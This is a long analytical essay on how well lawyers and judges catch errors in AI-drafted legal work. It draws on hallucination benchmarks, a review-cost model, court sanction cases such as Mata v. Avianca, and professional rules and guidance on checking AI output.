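Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve both the justification and the evidence. Under this proposal, a court would need evidence that its judges catch an AI tool's errors before it could cite their review as a safeguard.

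Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the AI Act, because Articles 9 and 15 keep a provider from relying on oversight alone. But Article 14 doesn't expressly require evidence from tests with real reviewers, and the court's assessment of fundamental rights doesn't need public approval.

### What else review is for

One reply is that human review has other purposes, which still matter when reviewers catch few errors. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, connects oversight with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. A judge can hear the builder explain why the floor was late, and she has to answer for her reasons, which he can contest on appeal. Her independence from the software company also matters.

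But they depend on her having a real influence on the outcome. If she signs whatever the tool produces, the builder has a named person to blame but nobody who has considered his case. The argument from accountability therefore supports only meaningful review.

Public trust is a less reliable guide to whether reviewers catch errors. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People regard decisions by a machine as less fair than decisions by a human judge, and giving a human the final say over an algorithm's recommendation closed at least part of that gap. This is a benefit, because courts need public confidence. But a court could gain the same confidence even if the judge never caught an error. Green makes a similar point about false security.

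A second reply is that the experiments mostly tested poor forms of review. Vaccaro and colleagues don't think their results make combining people and AI a bad idea, but they want researchers to look for better ways to divide the work. Only three of the experiments in their 2024 analysis tried a fixed division of tasks. In their 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results, though it may not have caused them. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more when the AI gave explanations. ZEW also cites an experiment in which a simple explanation helped more participants identify a biased algorithm.

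This second reply is plausible, but it is a reason to test better designs, and Green also asks for those tests before an institution relies on the review.

### Do stronger models need more review or less?

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more drafts than she spoils. Suppose the tool's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong drafts and introduces errors into a share *f* of the correct ones. Review then reduces errors when *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

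Suppose an AI tool gets 10 of every 100 draft judgments wrong. The judge corrects 6 of them and spoils 1 of the 90 good drafts, so her review cuts the number of wrong judgments from 10 to 5. A stronger model might get only 1 draft in 100 wrong, but that error is harder to spot, and she would catch it one time in five. If she still spoils about 1 good draft in 100, the court ends up with roughly 1.8 wrong judgments per 100, compared with 1 without her review. Her review now increases the number of wrong judgments, although the court still makes fewer than it did with the weaker tool.

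Language models may already be better than judges at parts of their job. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. *Judge AI* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, reports that a language model followed the law more accurately than human judges under nearly identical conditions. The model's formalism resembled that of law students, and few people would consider law students qualified to judge.

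Whether the model judged better depends on what judges are supposed to do. If they should sometimes soften a rule to reach a fair result, some of their departures from the law were not mistakes. The 2026 paper concludes that the question of replacing judges may depend less on progress in AI than on old puzzles in legal theory. Questions about limitation periods usually have a right answer, and a strong model may well find it more reliably than a tired judge. It is less clear what would count as the right price reduction for a floor that is ugly but usable.

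Stronger models give a judge less reason to recheck every routine calculation, because she is more likely to add errors than remove them. She still has almost as much reason to decide matters of judgment herself and answer for the result. Even rare errors can do widespread harm if every small-claims court in a country uses the same tool, since one misreading of the limitation rules could affect thousands of cases, while each judge sees only a few of them. Better models also make it harder to find out whether review works. A court would need about a thousand drafts to observe ten naturally occurring errors from a tool with a 1% error rate.

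## What errors must a reviewer of legal AI output find, and at what cost?

An error rate of 1% combines mistakes that take very different amounts of work to find. The table sorts them by the work needed to find them, from a single search to repeating the research.

| Error | Example in the flooring case | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | The cited decision does not exist | Searching for the citation |
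| Real case, wrong proposition | The decision exists but held the opposite | Reading the decision |
| Outdated or overruled law | The draft applies a limitation period that has since changed | Checking what happened to the source later |
| Wrong jurisdiction | The draft applies another country's rule on defective work | Knowing which law governs the contract |
| Misread facts | The draft gives the wrong delivery date | Comparing the draft with the file |
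| Omitted authority | The draft leaves out the leading case, which favours the builder | Doing the research again |

A basic citation check confirms that each cited case exists and that its name matches its number. It finds the first kind of error but almost none of the others, because overruled, foreign and misdescribed cases are all real. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) lists five conditions an authority must meet to support a legal claim. It must exist, apply in the jurisdiction, be current, have the legal status the system gives it and support the proposition. The basic check covers only the first. A draft whose authorities meet all five could still get the delivery date wrong.

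Legal databases offer a stronger check by putting a warning symbol on cases that later courts have rejected, but this check can still miss an AI tool's errors. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer in which the research tool Lexis+ AI presented a Californian rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that abolished the rule. A lawyer who checked the status of *Lopez* would have found no warning, because the decision itself was still valid. The paper also reports that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, perhaps because the software suppressed citations that carried a warning. The reader then has no citation to check for the statement most likely to be wrong.

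Omitted authority is even harder to find because nothing in the draft points to it. The judge can check every sentence and link and still not learn that the leading case is missing. Omitted facts are hard to find for the same reason. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), which deals with summaries of sworn pre-trial testimony, treats omissions and unsupported claims as separate problems and tries to bring both to the reviewer's attention.

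### The 2024 test of commercial research tools

The best-known measurements come from Magesh and colleagues, most of whom were at Stanford. Between March and May 2024, they put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

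Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition is much wider than the one some vendors used. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which could be true in the narrow sense that every link led to a real document. However, the study counted an accurate answer as correct even if it didn't fully address the question, so the hallucination rate excludes many omissions.

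Some errors were reversals, as when Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. U.S.*, for the opposite of what the Court had held. The tool also stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, where faulty reasoning about the retrieved text contributed to 61%. In 2024, a reviewer therefore had more reason to check whether the right cases had been retrieved when using Lexis, and to check the tool's reasoning about those cases when using Westlaw.

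These figures are out of date because the vendors have replaced the tools. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates were never estimates for ordinary research. The grading had limits too, as a fourth assessor who regraded a sample of 48 answers matched the original labels 85.4% of the time. If trained assessors disagree about roughly one answer in seven, no reviewer's detection rate can be measured very precisely.

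Newer commercial tools haven't ended the problem. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently used after August 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes how in October another federal court dealt with filings by someone who admitted relying on legal claims from one of Westlaw's AI tools without checking them. Single cases don't establish an error rate, but these show that having a reputable database behind the tool does not replace the need to read the source.

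### What the newer benchmarks count

The testing company Vals AI has published two reports on legal products. The first, from February 2025, covered seven tasks, including summarising documents, answering questions about them and building chronologies. Vals compared the output of tools such as CoCounsel and Harvey Assistant with reference answers, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

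The second report, from October 2025, is closer to the Stanford test. Practising lawyers, three legal research tools and ChatGPT answered the same 200 questions. Scott explains on Legal Cheek that Vals graded accuracy (whether the answer was substantively right), authoritativeness (whether valid legal sources supported it) and appropriateness (whether it could go to a client). For accuracy, the legal tools scored 78% to 81%, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On authoritativeness the legal tools led ChatGPT by six points, which Mondaq considers important because lawyers still have to verify the output. Even a right answer takes longer to check when its source is poor.

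Vals usefully separates accuracy from sources, but its results are of little help in judging the tools most lawyers have, because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and vLex withdrew its tool before publication (LawSites, 2025). Scores fell by 14 points on questions that required surveying the law in all 50 US states, where a tool can easily miss a jurisdiction or apply the wrong one.

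Later Vals results cover current models but measure other things. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* shows Claude Fable 5 in first place on 1 October 2026, with 88.56% on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. That score does not directly measure whether the model's citations are reliable. In November, Vals and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first guide for people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reports that the models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for referring people to local services and did better at explaining the law.

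Invented authority is the easiest error to find, and it seems to be disappearing from the best models' output. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked every cited section against the statute book. When the models answered from memory, all 13 proprietary ones invented none or almost none of the sections they cited, while some small open models invented up to about 24%.

The results for American case law are less reassuring. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then checked more than 8,000 case citations. It counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name belonged to a different reference. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These results are compatible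 with the Thai test. A country has far fewer statutes than judgments, so a model can learn the statutes better, and GPT-5.1, which dates from late 2025, is older than the models in the Thai test. Current models may well do better on cases too, but the rise after GPT-4o is a reason to measure this rather than assume it.

Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations into each document and draw them from less famous cases. The reviewer therefore has more to look up and is less likely to recognise a case and notice that its description is wrong.

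### One wrong claim in a long answer

An error rate also depends on whether claims or answers are counted. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, split the answers of eight retrieval systems into single claims and checked each one for support. On questions about the GDPR, 1.5% of the claims made by the best system, which paired GPT-5 with a keyword search, were unsupported or contradicted, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim.

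Both figures can be true because the answers were long, averaging about 18 claims each. If each claim independently has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, roughly 24% of 18-claim answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.985^18), which is close to what the researchers observed. A vendor can quote the error rate per claim and a critic the rate per answer, but a reviewer needs both, because she has to find one wrong claim among 18, and the 17 correct ones give her reason to relax.

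On a national civil code the same system did better, with errors in 1.2% of claims and 8.3% of answers. These figures may understate the errors, because a stricter count, limited to claims that the evidence contradicts, gave a higher figure of 16.6% of answers when it should have given a lower one. On further questions written by a legal expert, 22.5% of the system's GDPR answers and 33.8% of its civil-code answers contained unsupported claims. Das and colleagues also found that many systems accepted a false premise in the question. For example, when asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, a system might explain the procedure, although no such requirement exists.

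*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether another AI system could do the reading. It gave language models the full text of New York appeal decisions and asked whether each decision supported a short claim about it. The best models were right up to 97% of the time. They detected claims that the decision contradicted more reliably than claims it never addressed, which a tired human reader might also accept. The claims were artificial, though, and each model was given the right decision.

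Liu and colleagues made the task more realistic by having AI agents search for the sources themselves. Their best agent, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors planted in excerpts from legal briefs. It was reliable on non-existent cases, but caught 83.2% of misrepresented holdings and only 52.8% of wrong page references. It also found several genuine citation errors in state supreme court briefs that predate language models. But its combined score implies that more than half of its warnings in the benchmark were false alarms, even though about a quarter of the citations there were wrong. An ordinary brief would have a much smaller share of wrong citations, so even more of the warnings would be false, and someone has to check each one.

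### How much time does AI save?

The law-student trial mentioned earlier, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), is the most useful one for judging how much effort checking takes. The 127 students, from Minnesota and Michigan, worked with Vincent AI (a retrieval tool from vLex), with OpenAI's o1-preview or without AI. Their six assignments included writing a persuasive letter, analysing a complaint and drafting a non-disclosure agreement. A LawSites article (2025) gives the detailed results.

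| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of six assignments | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Reduction in time, on five of six | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work, in total | 3 | 11 |

Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview made students more accurate when one document supplied with the assignment contained everything they needed. An earlier trial of GPT-4 by Choi and colleagues had found large gains in speed but only slight and uneven gains in quality, so the newer tools were an advance. Two law firms helped fund the study. Schwarcz and colleagues disclose that OpenAI and vLex gave no money but let the students use their products for free.

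Students are not practitioners, and both tools date from 2024. Evidence from practising lawyers is thinner. Chien and Kim followed 91 legal aid lawyers who used AI in their own work, and those who received personal support reported better outcomes than the control group, according to AI World. These self-reports don't measure how many errors the lawyers missed. New Jersey's public defenders explored generative AI for their work and encountered hallucinations, a failure to handle legal nuance and incomplete output. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) calls such failure rates unacceptable in practice. A trial that gave practising lawyers AI drafts with known errors, and timed them until they were ready to sign, would provide better evidence of how many errors they miss and how long review takes.

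### Does checking use up the time saved?

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible, because every gain in speed brings a correspondingly greater need to check the output by hand. In Yuvaraj's account, this need arises because a language model has no connection to reality and doesn't show how it reached its output, while lawyers have strict duties of honesty and must not mislead the court. A year earlier, Magesh and colleagues described the same dilemma, in which lawyers either verify every proposition and lose much of the promised efficiency, or skip verification and neglect their duties.

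Yuvaraj presents the idea as a hypothesis in University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), and his paper contains no new measurements. A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), criticizes it for this and adds that lawyers adopt AI only for particular parts of a file. If a tool is bad at research, a firm can still use it for other work.

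The student trial allows a rough test of whether checking citations would cancel the time AI saves. If an assignment takes five hours without AI, a saving of 14% to 37% is 42 to 111 minutes. If a proper check takes four minutes per citation, that is enough time for 10 to 27 checks beyond any the students already did. Checking a letter with eight citations would take 32 minutes and leave some of the saving, but checking a research memo with 40 citations would take 160 minutes, more than the largest saving.

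This overstates the extra time in one way, because a lawyer who works without AI also reads the cases she cites, and her five hours already include that reading. Checking adds time only when the tool cites cases she would not have used, or when she has to look for something she would have known from doing the research herself. The first becomes a bigger problem if newer models cite more cases. The second matters most for omitted authority, because she has to repeat the tool's research to check for it.

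The result for Vincent AI counts against the strong form of the paradox. Students who used it finished faster and left about as many hallucinations in their work as students without AI, so they needed no extra checking to match the ordinary standard. The o1-preview result fits Yuvaraj's argument better, since those students also saved time but handed in more hallucinations, and removing them would have taken some of the time they saved. Neither result shows what would happen if the students had verified everything, which is Yuvaraj's standard. The paradox is therefore most plausible for long research documents full of unfamiliar citations, and least plausible when the reviewer already has the source, as when a tool summarises one complaint.

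### How many errors are left after review?

A simple formula connects the error rate with the quality of the review:

Errors left = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a court's drafting tool produces 1,000 citations in a month, 3% of them are wrong, and the judges detect 60% of the wrong ones. Then 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 12 wrong citations remain. If each check takes four minutes, checking all 1,000 takes about 67 hours. Four minutes is all the time the hurried judge had for a file. It is enough to find a decision and read the relevant passage, but not to read a long judgment.

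Now suppose a better model cuts the error rate to 0.3%. The results below are averages, so they include fractions of an error.

| | 3% wrong, 60% detected | 0.3% wrong, 60% detected | 0.3% wrong, 20% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Found by the reviewer | 18 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Left after review | 12 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Hours of checking | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Hours per error found | 3.7 | 37 | 111 |

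The court is better off with the better model in every column. But reviewers spend as long checking as before and find far fewer errors, so the checking will be harder for a court president to justify.

The detection rate could fall to 20% partly because people pay less attention when errors are rare, but it could also fall that far if the reviewer is just as careful as before. Suppose the original 30 errors were 15 invented cases, all of which she found, and 15 misstated holdings, of which she found 3, for a detection rate of 60%. If the better model no longer invents cases and its 3 remaining errors are all misstated holdings, she will find only 20% of them on average. A detection rate measured on last year's tool may therefore be much too high for this year's.

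The same breakdown shows that little of the original 60% came from legal judgment. Software that looks up citations could have found the 15 invented cases in minutes, and the reviewer would then have spent her 67 hours finding 3 errors.

She might do better to let software confirm that all 1,000 cases exist and spend her time on the citations that could change a result. If 100 of them decide whether a claim is out of time or who has to pay, she could give each one 20 minutes and finish in about 33 hours. That would let her read each passage in context, look for later decisions, and perhaps look for cases the draft left out. But nobody would read the other 900, so the court has to be right about which citations matter.

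## What makes lawyers and judges review AI output where Article 14 does not apply?

The builder's lawyer drafts the defence in the flooring case with a tool that the AI Act doesn't treat as high-risk, so the duty to check its output falls on him. His duty of competence requires him to know the law and the limits of his tools. His duty of candour requires him not to mislead the court and to correct any false statement he has made to it. If a trainee wrote the draft, he must supervise the trainee's work. If he signs the filing, he is responsible for it regardless of who or what wrote it.

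American federal courts enforce that last duty mainly through Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs or files a paper certifies that, as far as he can tell after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a basis in law. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes* (2025) quotes a state judge who took a similar view of a motion with bogus quotations, telling the lawyer, "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature".

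Judges are in a similar position for now, since no court tool has to meet Article 14 before December 2027. A judge who uses AI today checks its output because of her judicial duties and her court's own rules.

### Cases in which review failed

The first widely known failure to review AI output came to light in New York in 2023, and Judge Castel described it in detail in *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee during a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had little access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine". ChatGPT invented decisions that supported his argument. Schwartz was not admitted to the federal court, so Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but opened none of the cases,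 because he trusted Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years.

Two lawyers had handled the document, and neither had properly checked it. Avianca's lawyers reported in March that they couldn't find most of the cases. When the court ordered copies, LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up, and only in late May did the two lawyers admit where the cases came from. Castel found bad faith and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. They also had to write to each judge falsely named as the author of a decision, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted this earlier, so the penalty was at least partly for the cover-up.

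In June 2025, the Divisional Court in England dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a trainee barrister acting for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a man suing a bank for about £89 million had researched the law himself with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on that research without checking it, although clients normally rely on their lawyers to get the law right. Eighteen of the 45 cases cited in that case did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It considered the trainee's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but didn't start any, partly because she was so junior. It also concluded that guidance to the profession was not enough, and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures.

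A court in Florence was more lenient in March 2025. In a dispute over drawings printed on T-shirts, a company cited judgments of Italy's highest court that did not exist. Its lawyer said a colleague had found them with ChatGPT without his knowledge. The court criticised the failure to check them but refused to order compensation for abusive litigation, because the false citations only supported a defence the company had already raised and the other side had not shown that they caused any harm. The lawyer's failure was much like LoDuca's, but he received no penalty.

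In *Leiske v. Kidd*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided on 13 November 2026, a lawyer's brief attributed invented quotations to real cases (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). This happened even though he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After learning of the problem, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him, not the firm, to pay $2,500. A citation search would not have exposed the errors, because every case in the brief existed. He needed to read the cases, and he apparently didn't do so even when he knew which passages were wrong.

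Some lawyers may not realise that they have AI output to check. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a case in which a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an invented precedent. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

In a murder appeal reported in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, ChatGPT had invented police testimony. The lawyer needed to compare the brief with the trial record, since checking the citations would not have been enough.

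### What Charlotin's database can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his database had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material; an opponent's allegation is not enough. It omits errors that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer corrected before a judge wrote about them.

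The database shows that these failures recur in many countries and involve specialist legal tools as well as chatbots. It can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, a ratio of about 1 in 42,000. But many of the 40 million will have involved no AI, and the 955 are only the cases that came to light. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to require courts to report AI-related sanctions centrally. This would give a more complete count of sanctions, but measuring the error rate would also require checking a random sample of filings.

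Comparisons between countries are risky too. American cases make up about two-thirds of the entries, but Charlotin says his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to obtain there.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). A separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), classifies 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving unrepresented litigants and 18 as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures don't show which group makes more errors. They do show that many incidents involve people whom lawyers' professional duties don't cover. Courts can penalise people who represent themselves, but those people have no professional training to draw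 on and no licence to lose. If the customer in the flooring case writes her claim with a chatbot, no professional body can require her to check it.

### When the judge signs the error

Fictitious cases have also reached court orders. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, describes *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case in which the trial court refused the wife's request to reopen the case. The husband's lawyer had prepared the court's order, which relied on cases that didn't exist. On appeal, the lawyer added eleven more citations that were either hallucinated or irrelevant. The appeal court fined him $2,500 and vacated the order. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes the order as apparently the first known ruling for a party who seemed to rely on fake AI citations. The trial judge was in much the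 same position as a judge with a drafting tool, because someone else had written the order and it needed only a signature.

In July 2025, two federal judges had to withdraw rulings that their staff had drafted with AI. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix after lawyers pointed out false quotations and misstated outcomes. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order pausing a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The original order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

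The judges explained what had happened in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that became public in October 2025. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT without permission, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before their usual review was complete. These cases provide little evidence of how well judges catch AI errors, because the final checks never took place, but they do show that a review procedure is of little use if a draft can be issued without it.

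Neals, who had given his staff only verbal instructions, responded with a written AI policy. Wingate introduced a second, independent review of every draft and required staff to attach printed copies of the cited cases. Wingate's change is more concrete because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, but someone still has to read the printouts to find a misstated holding.

The number of judges at risk of such errors has probably grown. A Northwestern University study, reported in ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*, found in 2026 that over 60% of federal judges use AI tools in their judicial work. Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges, but a judge who signs a bad draft faces an appeal, public embarrassment or, in a serious case, a disciplinary complaint. All of these depend on someone noticing the error, and the losing party in a €1,800 case may not be able to afford a lawyer to look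 for it.

### How much checking do the rules demand?

Several bodies have written rules or guidance on how lawyers and judges should use AI. The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 in 2024, and the CCBE, which represents Europe's bars, published a guide on generative AI in 2025. The senior judiciary of England and Wales and UNESCO have issued guidance for courts. Italy has passed a statute, Law 132/2025. The table compares what each requires.

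| Rules | What a person must check | Does this depend on the task? |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | All analysis and citations in court filings; other output to an appropriate degree | Yes, and on the tool |
| CCBE guide | Output, before relying on it | Largely left to the lawyer's judgment |
| Guidance for judges in England and Wales | The accuracy of any information from AI, before using it | Yes; it advises against AI for legal research and analysis |
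| UNESCO guidelines | Output, with the decision left to the judge | Partly; courts should also assess a tool before adopting it |
| Italy's Law 132/2025 | No set depth of checking | It limits what AI may do |

Only the Italian law is binding on its own, but a court or regulator may use the other documents to decide what a careful lawyer or judge would have done.

The ABA goes furthest in adjusting the depth of review. Under the opinion, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise hundreds of contracts need not reread them all if she has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. This is sensible, because the test gives her some evidence of the tool's error rate on that task. The ABA also accepts that a tool made for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it has given her good reason to rely on it. That is riskier,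 because a run of good results also leads people to stop checking, and specialist research tools hallucinate too.

The English guidance distinguishes between tasks more usefully. It warns judges that AI is a poor way to find new information they can't verify independently, but says it may remind them of material they would recognise as correct. The judge in the flooring case could therefore ask a chatbot how a judgment on defective work is usually structured, because she would spot a bad answer immediately, but she shouldn't ask it for precedents she doesn't know.

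Italy's law regulates who decides more than how anyone checks AI output. It reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. Lawyers and other professionals may use AI only to support their work, in which human intellectual effort must prevail, and they must tell their clients about it. But the law doesn't specify what a judge must do before signing a draft, so one who signs after four minutes has still formally taken the decision herself.

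Some American courts are more specific. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required filings to be free of AI or checked by a person "using print reporters or traditional legal databases", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Lawyers embrace AI tools amid lack of uniform rules in courts*. This at least rules out relying on the chatbot to confirm that its own cases are real, as Schwartz did when it told him they were. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amendment to one state's court rules under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

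Rodriguez wants federal rule-makers to set a higher minimum standard. A lawyer would have to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point the brief cites it for, and review any AI-generated argument for logic, clarity and merit. The *Leiske* brief would have met the first requirement but not the second.

### Do sanctions reduce errors?

Sanctions did not stop the growth in known cases after *Mata*. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) from Vaquill, a legal AI vendor, uses Charlotin's data to count American decisions that involve a lawyer. The count was 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. Rodriguez concludes that the sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, and cites a court that said much the same in 2025. But far more lawyers used AI in 2026 than in 2024, and judges have learned what to look for, so errors per AI-assisted filing could have fallen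 even as cases rose.

More recently, the worldwide figures have fallen. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of about 19%. The fourth quarter had 117 cases by 23 November, although recent decisions may take time to reach the database. The decline is consistent with sanctions finally starting to work.

But Charlotin himself largely credits better models and tools. This is plausible but not certain, since Liu and colleagues found more false citations from GPT-5.1 than from the best GPT-4o release. The remaining errors may also be harder to see. In February, a US appeals court observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If tools stop inventing cases but continue to misdescribe real ones, judges will notice fewer errors, and the count will fall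 faster than the number of errors.

A better test would compare similar courts with different sanctions. Oregon would be a good starting point because its courts have been unusually severe. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court there dismissed the claims and ordered two lawyers to pay a total of $110,204.38 in penalties and the other side's fees, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions*. Researchers could check for errors in random samples of briefs filed in Oregon and a more lenient state before and after the large sanctions. No such study seems to exist yet, so the evidence that sanctions reduce errors is weak.

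A rough calculation suggests why small fines may do little to make lawyers check citations. Checking 40 citations at four minutes each takes 160 minutes, or $800 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. If a $5,000 fine were the only risk, a lawyer who cared only about money would skip the check unless she expected at least a 16% chance of being fined. If the fine were $110,000, a chance of less than 1% would be enough to make her check. The actual chance is probably low, because the brief must contain an error and someone must notice it. In the federal cases Rodriguez reviewed, individual penalties ranged from $250 to $7,500, though some lawyers also had to pay the other side's fees, which reached $85,567.75 in one case. The risk to their reputation or licence probably deters many lawyers more than the fine does.

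Deterrence also depends on the certainty and speed of punishment, and federal law reduces both. When a federal court in New York considers sanctions on its own initiative, it must find subjective bad faith. A lawyer for Michael Cohen therefore escaped sanctions after citing three fictitious cases, because he honestly believed another lawyer had found them. The court described his conduct as, at most, "extreme carelessness". Under this standard, a lawyer who never checks the citations can fare better than one who checks them and has doubts. If the opponent asks for sanctions instead, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw the filing without penalty. Rodriguez would apply an objective standard throughout and abolish the 21-day period for AI hallucinations.

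EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025) argues for restraint because these errors typically cause little substantive harm and courts should distinguish reckless lawyers from those who made an honest mistake. That distinction is fair, but the claim about harm is less convincing because it rests on errors that someone caught in time. The wife in *Shahid* initially lost because of fictitious law, and nobody knows how many similar orders still stand.

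Courts also often base the sanction on how a lawyer behaves after the error comes to light. The columnist Garner quotes a July 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court wanted such errors corrected "explicitly and without prompting". This gives lawyers a good reason to admit errors quickly, but may do less to make them read the cases before filing.

### The lawyer's duty and the vendor's design

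The best argument for a personal duty is that it gives lawyers a motive to check AI output, which no software feature can guarantee. A lawyer who could blame the tool, or point to the vendor's certificate, would have less reason to read the cited cases. In *Versant Funding*, a Florida case that Rodriguez discusses, the court held that lawyers must check every citation, fact and argument, and "cannot delegate that role to AI". The opposing lawyer also has a strong reason to look for mistakes. In a Minnesota case reported by the ABA Journal, a court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, which turned out to be fictitious. A judge's draft doesn't get this scrutiny until after she has signed it.

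But a duty to review AI output doesn't give a lawyer more time or make errors easier to find. Both depend largely on the lawyer's employer and the vendor. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes how outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that non-existent authorities appeared in eight filings. The lawyer who had used the AI thought that her legal platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself, but it did not check them. She should have found this out, but the vendor could have prevented the mistake by showing clearly which citations the software had looked up.

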